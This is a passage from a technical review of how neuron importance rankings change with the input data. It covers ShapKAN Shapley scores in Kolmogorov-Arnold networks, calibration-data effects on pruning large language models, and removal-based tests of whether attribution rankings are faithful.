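Like *Neuron Shapley*, ShapKAN gives each neuron a Shapley value, but it works one layer at a time and measures output instead of performance. The value of a set S is

v(S) = E_x[KAN_S(x)],

the average output when only the neurons in S pass anything to the next layer. For layers with fewer than eight neurons, Fan and colleagues compute the Shapley values exactly, and for wider layers they sample random orders. They mention an alternative, in which v is minus the average prediction error, but it needs labels, which new data often lack.

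### Four functions and three input ranges

The test used four known functions:

- the product x₁x₂
- the Bessel function exp(J₀(20x₁) + x₂²), where J₀ oscillates with shrinking waves
- the tanh function tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)), which jumps from about −1 to about 1 across a surface
- the exp-sine function exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²)

For each one, Fan and colleagues trained a network of shape [d, 5, 1], where d is the number of inputs, on 10,000 examples with every input between −1 and 1. They then scored the five neurons on 2,000 test examples from each of three ranges, [−1, 1], [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and repeated everything 50 times.

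The runs probably shared their starting weights, or even one trained network per function, because most standard deviations on the half ranges are below 0.01. Hidden neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so if each run had started from new random weights, the scores averaged for "neuron 0" would have come from unrelated neurons and probably varied more. If the runs did share weights, the results describe something closer to four networks than to 200.

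The next table gives Spearman's rho between the neuron ranking on the whole input range and the ranking on each half, calculated from the published averages. Neurons with equal rounded scores share a rank.

| Function | Magnitude, [−1, 0] | Magnitude, [0, 1] | Shapley, [−1, 0] | Shapley, [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bessel | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Tanh | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
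| Exp-sine | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

For the product, ranking neurons by magnitude gives the order 1, 2, 0, 4, 3 on the whole range and 0, 1, 2, 4, 3 on each half, so neuron 0 moves from third place to first. Ranking them by Shapley value gives 1, 0, 2, 4, 3 on all three ranges. For the Bessel function, the top two neurons stay the same when the range changes, and they are 0 and 1 by magnitude but 0 and 4 by Shapley value.

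In each of the four tasks, the Shapley ranking has the same top two neurons, in the same order, on every range, but the lower ranks change. In the tanh network, neuron 2 is last on the whole range and third on [0, 1], and in the exp-sine network, neuron 4 falls from third to last on [−1, 0]. Most of these neurons have small scores, so their order matters little for pruning. The top two neurons of the exp-sine network also came close to switching places on [0, 1], where their shares are 38% and 37%.

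Three of the four functions take the same value when every input changes sign, so [−1, 0] and [0, 1] are mirror images and add only one new condition. Individual neurons need not have this symmetry. In the tanh network, the neuron rankings by magnitude on the two halves have a rho of −0.7, even though the target function behaves identically on both. This supports the complaint that magnitude scores are unstable.

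The scores exaggerate that instability. Fan and colleagues say they normalised them, but the magnitude scores add up to 1 only on the whole range, and to between 1.3 and 1.75 on the halves. They cite a neuron in the Bessel network that scores 13% on the whole range and 27% and 32% on the halves. Rescaling the scores on each range to add up to 1 gives 13%, 17% and 20%, and leaves the rankings unchanged.

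### Pruning and recovering the formula

Fan and colleagues next pruned each network to the same size with both methods, retrained it, and measured the root-mean-square error on test data.

| Function | Kept by magnitude | Error | Kept by Shapley | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1, 2 | 0.00055 ± 0.00008 | 0, 1 | 0.00031 ± 0.00005 |
| Bessel | 0, 1 | 0.558 ± 0.030 | 0, 4 | 0.536 ± 0.013 |
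| Tanh | 0, 2 | 0.129 ± 0.041 | 0, 4 | 0.109 ± 0.013 |
| Exp-sine | 1 | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 2 | 0.612 ± 0.012 |

The Shapley choice has the lower average error for all four functions, but the difference is large compared with the standard deviations only for the product, where both errors are tiny. For the other three functions, the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the magnitude-based result. Fifty runs might be enough to show that these differences are real, but the reductions in average error are only 4%, 16% and 1%.

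Retraining also makes the comparison less informative about the original networks, because the remaining neurons can learn to compute what the removed ones did. Two neurons can compute a product exactly, so either pair could learn to do it.

The comparison also does not measure the harm from an unstable ranking. Fan and colleagues say that for the magnitude method they kept the neurons that ranked consistently high. Yet all eight sets in the table match the top-ranked neurons on the whole range, with one tie between neurons 2 and 3 of the tanh network. The lower errors therefore suggest that the Shapley score chose slightly better neurons on the training range. If they had pruned the product network using magnitude scores from either half of the range, they would have kept neurons 0 and 1, the same pair as with ShapKAN.

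They also tried to read the original formulas off the pruned networks. This requires human judgement, so they used one fixed model and did not repeat the test. For the product, with neurons scored on half the input range, the network pruned by Shapley scores gave x₁x₂ plus a small constant. The network pruned by magnitude gave −0.01x₂ + 0.01·exp(x₁) plus a constant, which is almost flat. They report that ShapKAN also recovered the tanh function better.

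The product result is hard to reconcile with the published scores. In this test, magnitude-based pruning removed neurons 0 and 1, which have the two highest magnitude scores on both half ranges. In the earlier pruning comparison, it removed neurons 0, 3 and 4. The paper gives the scoring range as [0, 1] in one place and [−1, 0] in another, but this does not explain the difference because the top two neurons are the same on both. The formula test may have used another trained network with different numbering. If it used the same network, correct magnitude-based pruning would have kept the same pair as ShapKAN and led to the same formula, so the failure is weak evidence against the magnitude score.

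Larger networks for census income, handwritten digits and Airbnb listings also did better after Shapley pruning than after magnitude pruning. Fan and colleagues describe no covariate shift in those tests, and an ordinary neural network of similar size performed strongly on all three.

### Each Shapley value is an average contribution

Only the experiment supports the claim of shift invariance. The three Shapley properties that Fan and colleagues list concern how to divide v among the neurons for one input distribution, and v itself is an average over that distribution.

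In a network with one hidden layer, the score is simpler than it looks. Let cᵢ(x) be the amount that neuron i adds to the output, which is its outgoing curve applied to the sum of its incoming curves. The output neuron only adds, so KAN_S(x) is the sum of cᵢ(x) over the neurons in S. Therefore

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = E[cᵢ(x)],

whichever neurons are already in S. The Shapley value averages these differences, which are all equal, so it is the neuron's mean signed contribution to the output. The 32 subsets of five neurons reduce to five averages.

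A single random order would therefore give the exact Shapley values for a given set of inputs. But Fan and colleagues report that the error of their sampled values on the four functions falls as they use more orders. The formula does not explain this decrease for networks with one hidden layer, so the code or the networks in that test may differ from the description.

The neurons' values must add up to the average output, which usually changes with the inputs. For the product, the average is 0 when the inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and 0.25 when they are spread evenly over either half, so at least one neuron's value must change when the range is halved. The ranking can change too, as it did for the same score in the previous section's ReLU network once more than two-thirds of the inputs were positive.

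Invariance to "input parameterization" is also different from invariance to covariate shift. If we record x in new units and adjust the first layer's curves to match, every activation stays the same, and so does the magnitude score. The experiment instead changed which inputs the network received.

In deeper networks, later curves act on sums of neurons, so a neuron's effect depends on which others are present and the Shapley calculation no longer reduces to a mean. But v is still an average over the inputs, so adding depth does not supply the missing guarantee.

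### Constants can hold a neuron at the top

A neuron's mean contribution includes any constant it adds to the output, so the mean can be large even when the contribution barely changes from one sample to another. Suppose one neuron contributes 5 + 0.1x and another contributes 3x. The second neuron causes nearly all the variation in the output. The scores below are for x spread evenly over each range.

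| Score | 5 + 0.1x and 3x, on [−1, 1] | 5 + 0.1x and 3x, on [0, 1] | First in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute mean contribution (ShapKAN) | 5.00 and 0 | 5.05 and 1.50 | 5 + 0.1x |
| Mean absolute contribution (outgoing L1 norm) | 5.00 and 1.50 | 5.05 and 1.50 | 5 + 0.1x |
| Standard deviation of the contribution | 0.06 and 1.73 | 0.03 and 0.87 | 3x |

All three rankings are stable, but the first two favour a neuron that retraining could replace with a constant. In removal tests on language models, some rankings are also stable without being faithful.

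The training data do not determine which neuron holds the constant. If we move the 5 to the other neuron, the contributions become 0.1x and 5 + 3x, the network computes the same function, and the ShapKAN order reverses. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) describes a similar freedom to move constants between the inner and outer curves of a KAN. One convention it considers removes this freedom by requiring each neuron's contribution to average zero. Under that convention, every ShapKAN score on the same distribution would be zero.

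The published scores for the product network look like the result of constants that cancel. *KAN 2.0* (2024) reports that a KAN trained on a product learns to use two neurons and the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

Without added constants, the two terms have means of equal size on [−1, 1], so each neuron has a 50% share of the Shapley scores. On either half range, the shares become 87.5% and 12.5%. Adding 1 to the first term and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the product unchanged, but the shares then move only from 50% each to 55% and 45%. In Fan and colleagues' network, neuron 1's share rises from 49% to 55%, and the combined share of the other four falls from 51% to about 45%. Added constants would explain why the shares moved so little, but other curves could produce the same numbers, and only examining the learned curves would show which explanation is right.

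On both half ranges in the experiment, x and y have the same sign, so it did not test a shift to opposite signs. If x lies in [0, 1] and y in [−1, 0], the second neuron ranks first, with or without the added constants. This reversal is faithful, because (x − y)² varies more than (x + y)² on these inputs.

### Scores that leave constants out

*KAN 2.0* had already replaced the L1 norm with a score based on standard deviations, which constants do not affect. The calculation starts with a score of 1 at the output and works backwards. Each curve entering a neuron gets that neuron's score multiplied by the standard deviation of the curve's output and divided by the standard deviation of the neuron's total. A neuron's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing curves. With one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's score is the standard deviation of cᵢ divided by that of the output. For 5 + 0.1x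 and 3x, the scores are 0.03 and 0.97 on the whole range and on either half.

The change was meant to account for later layers, since a curve can have a large L1 norm and still feed a part of the network that doesn't affect the output. In one test, the network learned (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², in which all four inputs matter equally. The new score ranked them equally, while the L1 norm ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂.

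Fan and colleagues may have compared ShapKAN with this newer score without saying so. They describe the L1 norm as the baseline, but they refer to pykan, whose current version prunes by the *KAN 2.0* score. That score divides each contribution's standard deviation by that of the total, so with one hidden layer and one output the scores always add up to at least 1. The original rule uses undivided L1 norms, whose sum can also be below 1. The sums of 1.3 to 1.75 on the half ranges are therefore consistent with the *KAN 2.0* score. If Fan and colleagues did use it, some of the instability in the magnitude rankings may be real changes in how much each neuron varies.

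The *KAN 2.0* score still depends on the sample. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) uses a KAN attribution score to rank material descriptors and specifies that the network must first run on a "representative dataset". The standard deviation can also overrate neurons that cancel each other. Contributions of 10x and −10x both have large standard deviations, but removing both would not change their sum.

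A Shapley value can avoid both problems if v measures performance and absent neurons are set to their means. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) uses performance as v, but the choice of replacement value also matters. If the true outcome is 5 + 3.1x and v is minus the mean squared error, setting absent neurons to zero gives 25.1 for the neuron with the constant and 3.1 for the other. Setting them to their means, as in *Neuron Shapley*, gives 0.10 and 3.1. When the network fits the outcome exactly, the Shapley value computed with means equals the covariance between the neuron's contribution and the output, so it is zero for both members of the cancelling pair. Covariate shift can change this value only by changing the neuron's part in the output's variation.

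Another option is to rank edges without using data. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (Mysore, 2026) ranks the edges of forecasting KANs by the difference between the highest and lowest points of each edge's curve over the range its spline covers. Adding a constant to the curve does not change this score, and neither does covariate shift after training. On weather data, deleting the top edges by this score had 20 times the effect of deleting the top edges by a data-weighted score, which multiplies each edge's output by the forecast's sensitivity to it. This is good evidence for the data-free score on one dataset, but the score would overrate an edge whose new inputs all fell on a flat stretch of its curve.

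### Outside the training range

Both half ranges lie inside [−1, 1], so the experiment does not test extrapolation, which could be especially hard for KANs. Each spline covers a limited range, and a short distance past the end all its polynomial pieces are zero, leaving only the SiLU term. Liu and colleagues adjust the ranges during training to match the activations, but new inputs can still fall outside them after training. A neuron's contribution would then come from the SiLU term, which was never fitted to data in that region, and the neuron's rank could change under any score that uses the new inputs.

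No other group seems to have published a replication of ShapKAN. A useful replication would train many networks from different starting weights and score them on inputs with opposite signs and on inputs beyond 1.

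## Neuron rankings in large models when the scoring data change

The networks in the ShapKAN experiment had five hidden neurons each. A layer of a large language model has thousands, and engineers rank them mainly to decide which to prune. Pruning is a natural test of a ranking under changed inputs, because an engineer scores the neurons on a small calibration set, deletes the lowest-ranked ones, and then uses the smaller model on text that may be different. If the ranking fits only the calibration text, some of the deleted neurons will be important for other text, and the model will do worse on it. The usual scores are computed without labels, so for a fixed model they can change only if the input text changes.

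### Two scores based on activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has a feed-forward block with many neurons. For each token, neuron j produces an activation aⱼ and adds aⱼwⱼ to the block's output, where wⱼ is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights.

Wanda, a pruning method from 2023, gives the weight from neuron j to output i the score

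|wᵢⱼ| · ‖aⱼ‖₂,

where ‖aⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the neuron's squared activations summed over the calibration tokens. A variant, Wanda-sp, combines the scores of a neuron's outgoing weights into one score for the neuron. FLAP, the method of *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023), scores a neuron by

Var(aⱼ) · ‖wⱼ‖₂².

Replacing the neuron's activation with its calibration average āⱼ removes (aⱼ − āⱼ)wⱼ from the block's output, and the FLAP score is the mean squared size of that change. FLAP makes the same replacement when it prunes, so adding a constant to the output doesn't raise a neuron's FLAP score, though it does raise its Wanda score. Both scores are magnitude-based, because neither measures how removing the neuron affects the model's final output.

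Suppose two neurons have the same outgoing weights. Neuron A has an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while neuron B has an activation of 1 on every token. Both have a root-mean-square activation of 1, so Wanda-sp scores them equally. A ranks first in text where its trigger is four times as common, because its root-mean-square activation rises to 2, and last in text without the trigger, where it scores 0. FLAP gives B a score of 0 on all three texts, so A ranks first wherever its trigger occurs.

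### How far the ranks move

Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, measured how much real rankings change. They ranked the neurons of each layer on two texts, A and B, and defined the rank drift of neuron i as

dᵢ = |r_A(i) − r_B(i)| / (N − 1),

where r is the neuron's rank and N is the number of neurons in the layer. A drift of 0 means that the neuron kept its place, and a drift of 1 means that it moved from one end of the ranking to the other.

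Neuron rankings from two samples of the same text had a median rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.62 between rankings from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, a set of Wall Street Journal stories, so sampling noise explains little of the change. If these are Spearman correlations, the average squared change in a neuron's rank, measured as a fraction of the layer, is about (1 − ρ)/6. A typical neuron would then move by about 25% of the layer when the text changes, compared with 6% on resampling and 41% between unrelated rankings. In LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 Meta model with 11,008 feed-forward neurons per layer, 25% is about 2,800 places.

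A change in rank affects pruning only if it moves a neuron across the cut-off. If the two sets of ranks are related roughly as in a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation of 0.62 means that about 72% of the neurons in the top half on one text are also in the top half on the other. At 0.98 the figure is 94%, and for unrelated rankings it is 50%.

Some neurons barely drifted in rank, while others moved far. This may be partly because of how closely their scores were spaced. Where many neurons have almost equal scores, a small change in score moves a neuron past hundreds of others, while a neuron whose score is well separated from the rest can change just as much and keep its rank. Rank drift therefore depends on how closely the scores are spaced as well as on how sensitive the neuron is to the text.

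Liu and colleagues used FLAP to prune LLaMA2-7B to about half its size, with one ranking from WikiText-2 and another from Penn Treebank. On the dataset it came from, each ranking gave lower perplexity than the other ranking did, which means the model predicted the next token better. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 42.8 with the WikiText-2 ranking and 63.9 with the Penn Treebank ranking. On Penn Treebank, it was 152.5 and 119.6, respectively. But on seven tests of common sense and reading, which resemble neither dataset closely, the two pruned models had average accuracies of 41.5% and 40.6%. Rankings can differ a great deal and still lead to almost the same average accuracy, either because many neurons are interchangeable or because both rankings suit those tests equally badly.

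### Using the drift to prune

GPrune-LLM starts from an existing score such as FLAP's and adds three steps:

1. It sorts each layer's neurons into groups whose members have similar weights and similar rank drift. Neurons then compete mainly within their group, so one that is unusually active on the calibration text no longer displaces a steadier neuron elsewhere.
2. It looks for groups whose internal order changes a lot between the two texts and whose average score on the main text is not among the highest. It re-scores each of these groups on whichever text gives more similar rankings across separate samples.
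3. It learns a pruning threshold for each group, subject to a fixed total size. Training moves the thresholds so that the pruned model predicts text well and its outputs match those of the original, while the weights stay as they were.

The second step chooses a text because its ranking is repeatable, but a repeatable ranking is not necessarily correct. Choosing the text at random instead lowered average accuracy from 46.40% to 44.21%, so repeatability was a useful criterion in this case.

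With WikiText-2 as the main text and Penn Treebank as the second, GPrune-LLM raised the average accuracy of LLaMA2-7B at 50% retention from FLAP's 41.52% to 46.40%. The original model scores 62.91%, so the method recovered a little under a quarter of the accuracy FLAP had lost. Much of the gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which FLAP scored 39.6%, worse than guessing, and GPrune-LLM scored 53.3%. Without BoolQ, the average gain falls from 4.9 points to 3.4.

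Most of the improvement does not depend on rank drift. Learned thresholds alone, with arbitrary groups of equal size, reached 44.92%. Grouping by weights and drift raised this to 45.18%, and re-scoring raised it to 46.40%. Each figure comes from a single run. When Liu and colleagues repeated another version of the method with three random seeds, the results ranged from 45.65% to 47.22%, so the 0.26-point gain from grouping could easily be chance. In a separate test with re-scoring and learned thresholds, the final groups beat arbitrary ones by 0.94 points, but an earlier, unrefined version did 1.46 points worse than arbitrary groups.

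The groups also depend on the choice of texts. When Liu and colleagues replaced one of the two texts, about 29% of the neurons changed groups.

The method changed the pruning where ranks were unstable. In the 20% of groups with the most drift, it kept 35% of the neurons and FLAP kept 44%, and the Jaccard overlap between the two kept sets was 0.31. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.24, so the two selections matched only slightly better than chance. In the most stable 20% of groups, the overlap was 0.71.

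### Why a second text is not always a remedy

When a ranking depends on the text used for scoring, the obvious remedy is to use more than one text. Liu and colleagues combined WikiText-2 with Penn Treebank by averaging the two scores, averaging the two ranks, or pooling the texts before scoring. The table gives average accuracy for LLaMA2-7B at 50% retention. FANG is a 2026 method that groups neurons by the contexts they respond to and gives more weight to the tokens that matter to each group.

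| Base score | WikiText-2 only | Scores averaged | Ranks averaged | Texts pooled | GPrune-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANG | 45.71 | 42.18 | 42.77 | 42.04 | 47.22 |
| FLAP | 41.52 | 40.79 | 40.98 | 40.68 | 46.40 |
| Wanda-sp | 39.37 | 40.37 | 42.01 | 39.03 | 45.02 |

With FANG, adding the second text lowered the model's average accuracy on the seven tests by about three points or more, well beyond the variation between seeds. But the pooled ranking fitted the new text better, improving perplexity on Penn Treebank from 154 to 114.

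A likely reason is that a ranking from pooled text estimates neuron importance for a mix of encyclopedia text and financial news. The accuracy tests cover everyday physical situations and school science, so shifting the ranking towards financial news does not necessarily make it more relevant to them. The pruned model also has a fixed size, so keeping more neurons for the news means removing others.

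However, the size of the loss depends on the score. FLAP lost less than one point, which may be noise. Wanda-sp gained 2.6 points when the ranks were averaged, although its starting accuracy was only a few points above guessing. Averaging ranks limits how far one very large score can lift a neuron, which may matter more for Wanda-sp than for the others. The experiment shows that adding a second text can reduce accuracy, but it used only one pair of texts and does not show that mixing is generally a bad idea.

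### What an average accuracy hides

Earlier studies left unclear how much the choice of calibration data matters, and many of them rank single weights instead of neurons. Williams and Aletras, in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), concluded that the choice "can substantially influence" a compressed model. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) tested pretraining text, task data and nonsense strings, and found that C4, a broad sample of web text, was dependable but not the best choice. The FLAP paper reported that average accuracy differed by only two points between C4 and WikiText-2, but by more than eight on one test.

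The effect also varies by task. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that the calibration text strongly affected sentiment classification and question answering but had little effect on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. According to *NIRVANA* (2025), the result may not depend mainly on how coherent the calibration text looks to a person.

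Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, argue that averages understate how much the choice of calibration data matters. They removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, another Meta model, using calibration data from 15 sources and several mixtures. Each number below is the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original model's. MetaMath contains mathematics problems, and the even mix draws equally on general, common-sense, code and mathematics text.

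| Method and calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| SparseGPT, MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| SparseGPT, even mix | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |
| Wanda, C4 | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 34.0 |
| Wanda, even mix | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| Weight size, no text | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 |

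With C4 as the calibration text, the SparseGPT model lost almost all its ability to write code, but its common-sense score was within a point of the score with the even mix. The choice of calibration text would therefore seem to hardly matter if only common sense were tested.

SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to fit the calibration text, so its results depend on more than the ranking. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so it is the better test of ranking. Wanda gained 3.8 points from the even mix, while SparseGPT gained 18.8. Much of the damage from a poor calibration set under SparseGPT may therefore come from the adjustment rather than from choosing the wrong weights.

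The last row shows that a ranking can change with the data and still be much better than one that never changes. Ranking weights by size gives the same order whatever the text, but it preserved far less of the model's ability than Wanda did with any calibration text for which Xu and colleagues report Wanda's results.

The even mix beat each source used alone, which seems to contradict the result for FANG. One difference is that Xu and colleagues mixed the kinds of text their tests covered, whereas Liu and colleagues added financial news to the calibration text for a model they tested on common sense. The even mix also kept its advantage on other benchmarks that shared no tasks with the calibration data. Together, the two studies suggest that adding calibration text helps when it resembles the inputs the pruned model will receive, and that variety alone is not enough.

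### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons of each layer among many experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A change of text can therefore change a neuron's importance in two ways, by changing its activations or by changing how often its expert runs. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored neurons in six such models by

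√(Σ (p·aⱼ)²) · ‖wⱼ‖₂,

where p is the routing weight that the router gives the neuron's expert on each token, and the sum runs over the calibration tokens. This is close to Wanda-sp with routing included.

One study compared the top 6.25% of neurons across nine kinds of text, such as medical questions and computer code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, depending on the model. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%. Format also affected the overlap. Averaged over several cut-offs, multiple-choice and free-form text on the same subject shared 35% of their top neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A calibration set on the right subject but in the wrong format may therefore still give a poor ranking.

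Routing explains only part of the difference. Even after Zhou and colleagues divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received, samples of the same kind shared more top neurons than samples of different kinds in every model.

Zhou and colleagues also kept the text fixed and compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The median rank correlation of neurons was 0.97 in one model family and 0.85 in another, both higher than the 0.62 between Wikipedia and newspaper text in LLaMA2-7B. This comparison is loose because the scores and models differ, but it suggests that new text can reorder neurons more than fine-tuning does.

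They then pruned half of the expert neurons, based on the sum of each neuron's scores over eleven kinds of text. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, kept 61.04% of its original performance on average over 13 tests. When they used only the five kinds that involve generating text, it kept 70.12%, and its score on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, rose from 4.0% to 66.8%.

With the new calibration set, performance on the seven generation tests rose from 35.6% to 61.6% of the original, but performance on the six multiple-choice tests fell from 90.7% to 80.0%. Based on these figures, the new set is better only if generation makes up more than about 29% of the work. Two coding tests account for almost four-fifths of the improvement in generation, so the choice also depends on how much of the work is code.

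The second calibration set was also smaller, with 640 texts instead of 1,408. The smaller size is unlikely to explain the improvement, because larger sets generally helped when Zhou and colleagues used the same scoring rule and varied only the number of texts.

Adding up a neuron's scores across kinds of text can favour the kinds that produce large activations. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues tried dividing each kind's scores by their total in the layer and scoring each neuron by its highest share on any kind, which protects neurons that matter for only one kind of text. At 50% retention, this method did worse than simple addition in five of the six models, and Qwen3 kept only 44.5% of its performance. At 75% retention, it did better in three models, tied in one and did worse in two. Protecting specialised neurons may work only when enough neurons are retained to keep the widely used ones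 too.

### Changed circuits as a warning sign

A change in a model's internal rankings may also be a sign that the model is becoming less accurate. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, tested this idea on vision transformers, which are image models built like language models. They first extract a circuit, a graph of the model's components in which each connection is weighted by its causal effect on the output. Their Circuit Shift Score is the distance between the circuits for the original images and for new ones. The model stays fixed, and the new images need no labels.

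The score is based on connections rather than single neurons. *Inside-Out* defines several versions of the distance, including one that uses Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of connections and another that uses the Jaccard overlap of the top-ranked connections. The tests covered changes in artistic style, hospital, region and year, and also blurred and snowy photographs.

The score's correlation with performance on the new images was on average 34.1% better than that of existing label-free measures, such as the model's confidence. This figure is a relative improvement, not the correlation itself, so users can't infer from it how much accuracy will drop at a given score.

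A circuit can also change without an error, because a faithful ranking can reverse while the predictions stay correct, as in the toy model x₁² + 3x₂. The link between circuit change and accuracy is empirical and has to be calibrated for each model. Peng and colleagues calibrate it by using a set of artificially altered images to choose the score at which to raise an alarm.

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use circuits to compare models before data from the new domain are available. Their score is high when a model's circuit for a class, such as "dog", stays similar across domains and differs from its circuits for other classes. They ranked 48 models this way on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The rank correlation with accuracy on an unseen domain was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a common measure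 of how similar two sets of activations are.

The paper also proves that the ranking of models becomes correct as the number of sampled domains grows. But the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy across domains have higher circuit scores, which is the main thing a user would want to know. The evidence for that assumption is the measured correlation.

A correlation of 0.88 is also less impressive on PACS than it sounds, because accuracy on the training domain alone can reach it. When Peng and colleagues tested another collection of models on the same images, that accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the new domain. Their own circuit-based measure for choosing between models reached about 0.90.

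## Testing rankings by removing the neurons

A ranking that barely changes with the text is not necessarily a good basis for pruning. A ranking by weight size never changes with the text, but in the previous section it preserved far less of a model's ability than Wanda did. Researchers test whether a ranking is faithful by removing the ranked units and measuring the damage.

### Removing from both ends of the ranking

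Least-relevant-first removal takes units from the bottom of the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, removing many of them should do little harm to performance. Most-relevant-first removal starts again from the intact model and takes units from the top, which should make performance fall quickly. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared both orders with a random order on image pixels. The classifier's score fell fastest when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) defines the same two orders for a version of the test that retrains the model after removal.

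Both ends of a ranking need testing because it can be right at only one. Suppose a network has six units, of which only A and B matter, and a method ranks A first and B last. Removing A does a lot of damage, as removing the top unit should, but removing B does too, which shows that the bottom of the ranking is wrong.

### An audit of seven scoring methods

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ran this test on five language models: three from the LLaMA-3 family, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They ranked and removed rows of weight matrices. Each row holds the weights that produce one number in the matrix's output, and they removed a row by setting its weights to zero, so that this number is always zero. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows in its attention and feed-forward blocks, all of which they ranked together. They did not retrain the model after removing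 any rows.

They measured damage mainly by perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token and T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B scores 10.6 on WikiText-2. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would score about 128,000. Above that level the model is simply broken, and differences between scores mean little.

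Four of the seven scoring methods, or selectors, are simple: random scores, the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output (mean activation), and a version of Wanda adapted to rows. The other three trace a row's influence on the model's prediction:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and passes "relevance" backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If contributions of 6 and 4 made up a unit's value of 10, the two inputs get 60% and 40% of its relevance.
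- Integrated gradients (IG) works as it does for input features, averaging slopes along a path. Here the path starts from a baseline of zero and has 16 steps.
- The combined ranking averages each row's rank under LRP and IG.

The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The stability columns compare rankings from 8 and 128 samples of WikiText-2, and the overlap is the Jaccard index of the two bottom 30% sets. The perplexities use the 128-sample rankings.

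| Selector | Rank correlation | Overlap | Perplexity, bottom 30% removed | Perplexity, top 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 1 (uses no data) | 1 | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda, by row | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
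| Random | – | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Removing the rows that the three most stable methods ranked as unimportant broke the model, just as random removal did. LRP had the least stable ranking, and about 22% of its bottom rows changed when the number of samples rose from 8 to 128. Yet the perplexity after removal was similar, at 1,092 with 8 samples and 830 with 128, so many of the rows that changed must have been roughly interchangeable.

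Stability is a poor indicator of whether a ranking is faithful, and instability is not a good sign either. IG was more stable than LRP, and removing neurons by its ranking did less damage.

A model with a perplexity of 830 is also far from working. On eight tests of reasoning and reading, the intact model averaged 67.1%. Removing the 30% of rows that LRP ranked lowest reduced the average to 29.2%, slightly below the 31.6% for random removal. IG did better, averaging 38.3% after the same share of rows was removed and 58.4% when only 10% were removed.

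LRP, IG and their combination kept perplexity below 1,000 at 30% removal in all five models, while no other selector got below 48,000. But at 10% removal on Gemma-3-12B, the two stable scores, Wanda and mean activation, did better. Removing the rows they ranked lowest left perplexity at 19.0, the same as the intact model, compared with 36.3 for LRP and 57.1 for IG. At 20%, both stable scores broke the model, so a ranking that works for light pruning can fail for heavier pruning.

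Removing the top 30% of rows reveals little about a ranking, because removing that many at random also breaks LLaMA-3.1-8B. Removing 5% is more informative. Removing the top 5% by mean activation gave a perplexity of 715,000, close to LRP's 611,000, so mean activation ranks some essential rows highly. Wanda failed at both ends of its ranking, since removing its bottom 5% gave a higher perplexity (77,800) than removing its top 5% (38,100).

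### Choosing layers and choosing rows

A single ranking of all rows also determines how many are removed from each layer. To separate this effect from the choice of rows, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, but took the same number from each layer as when they used the LRP or IG ranking.

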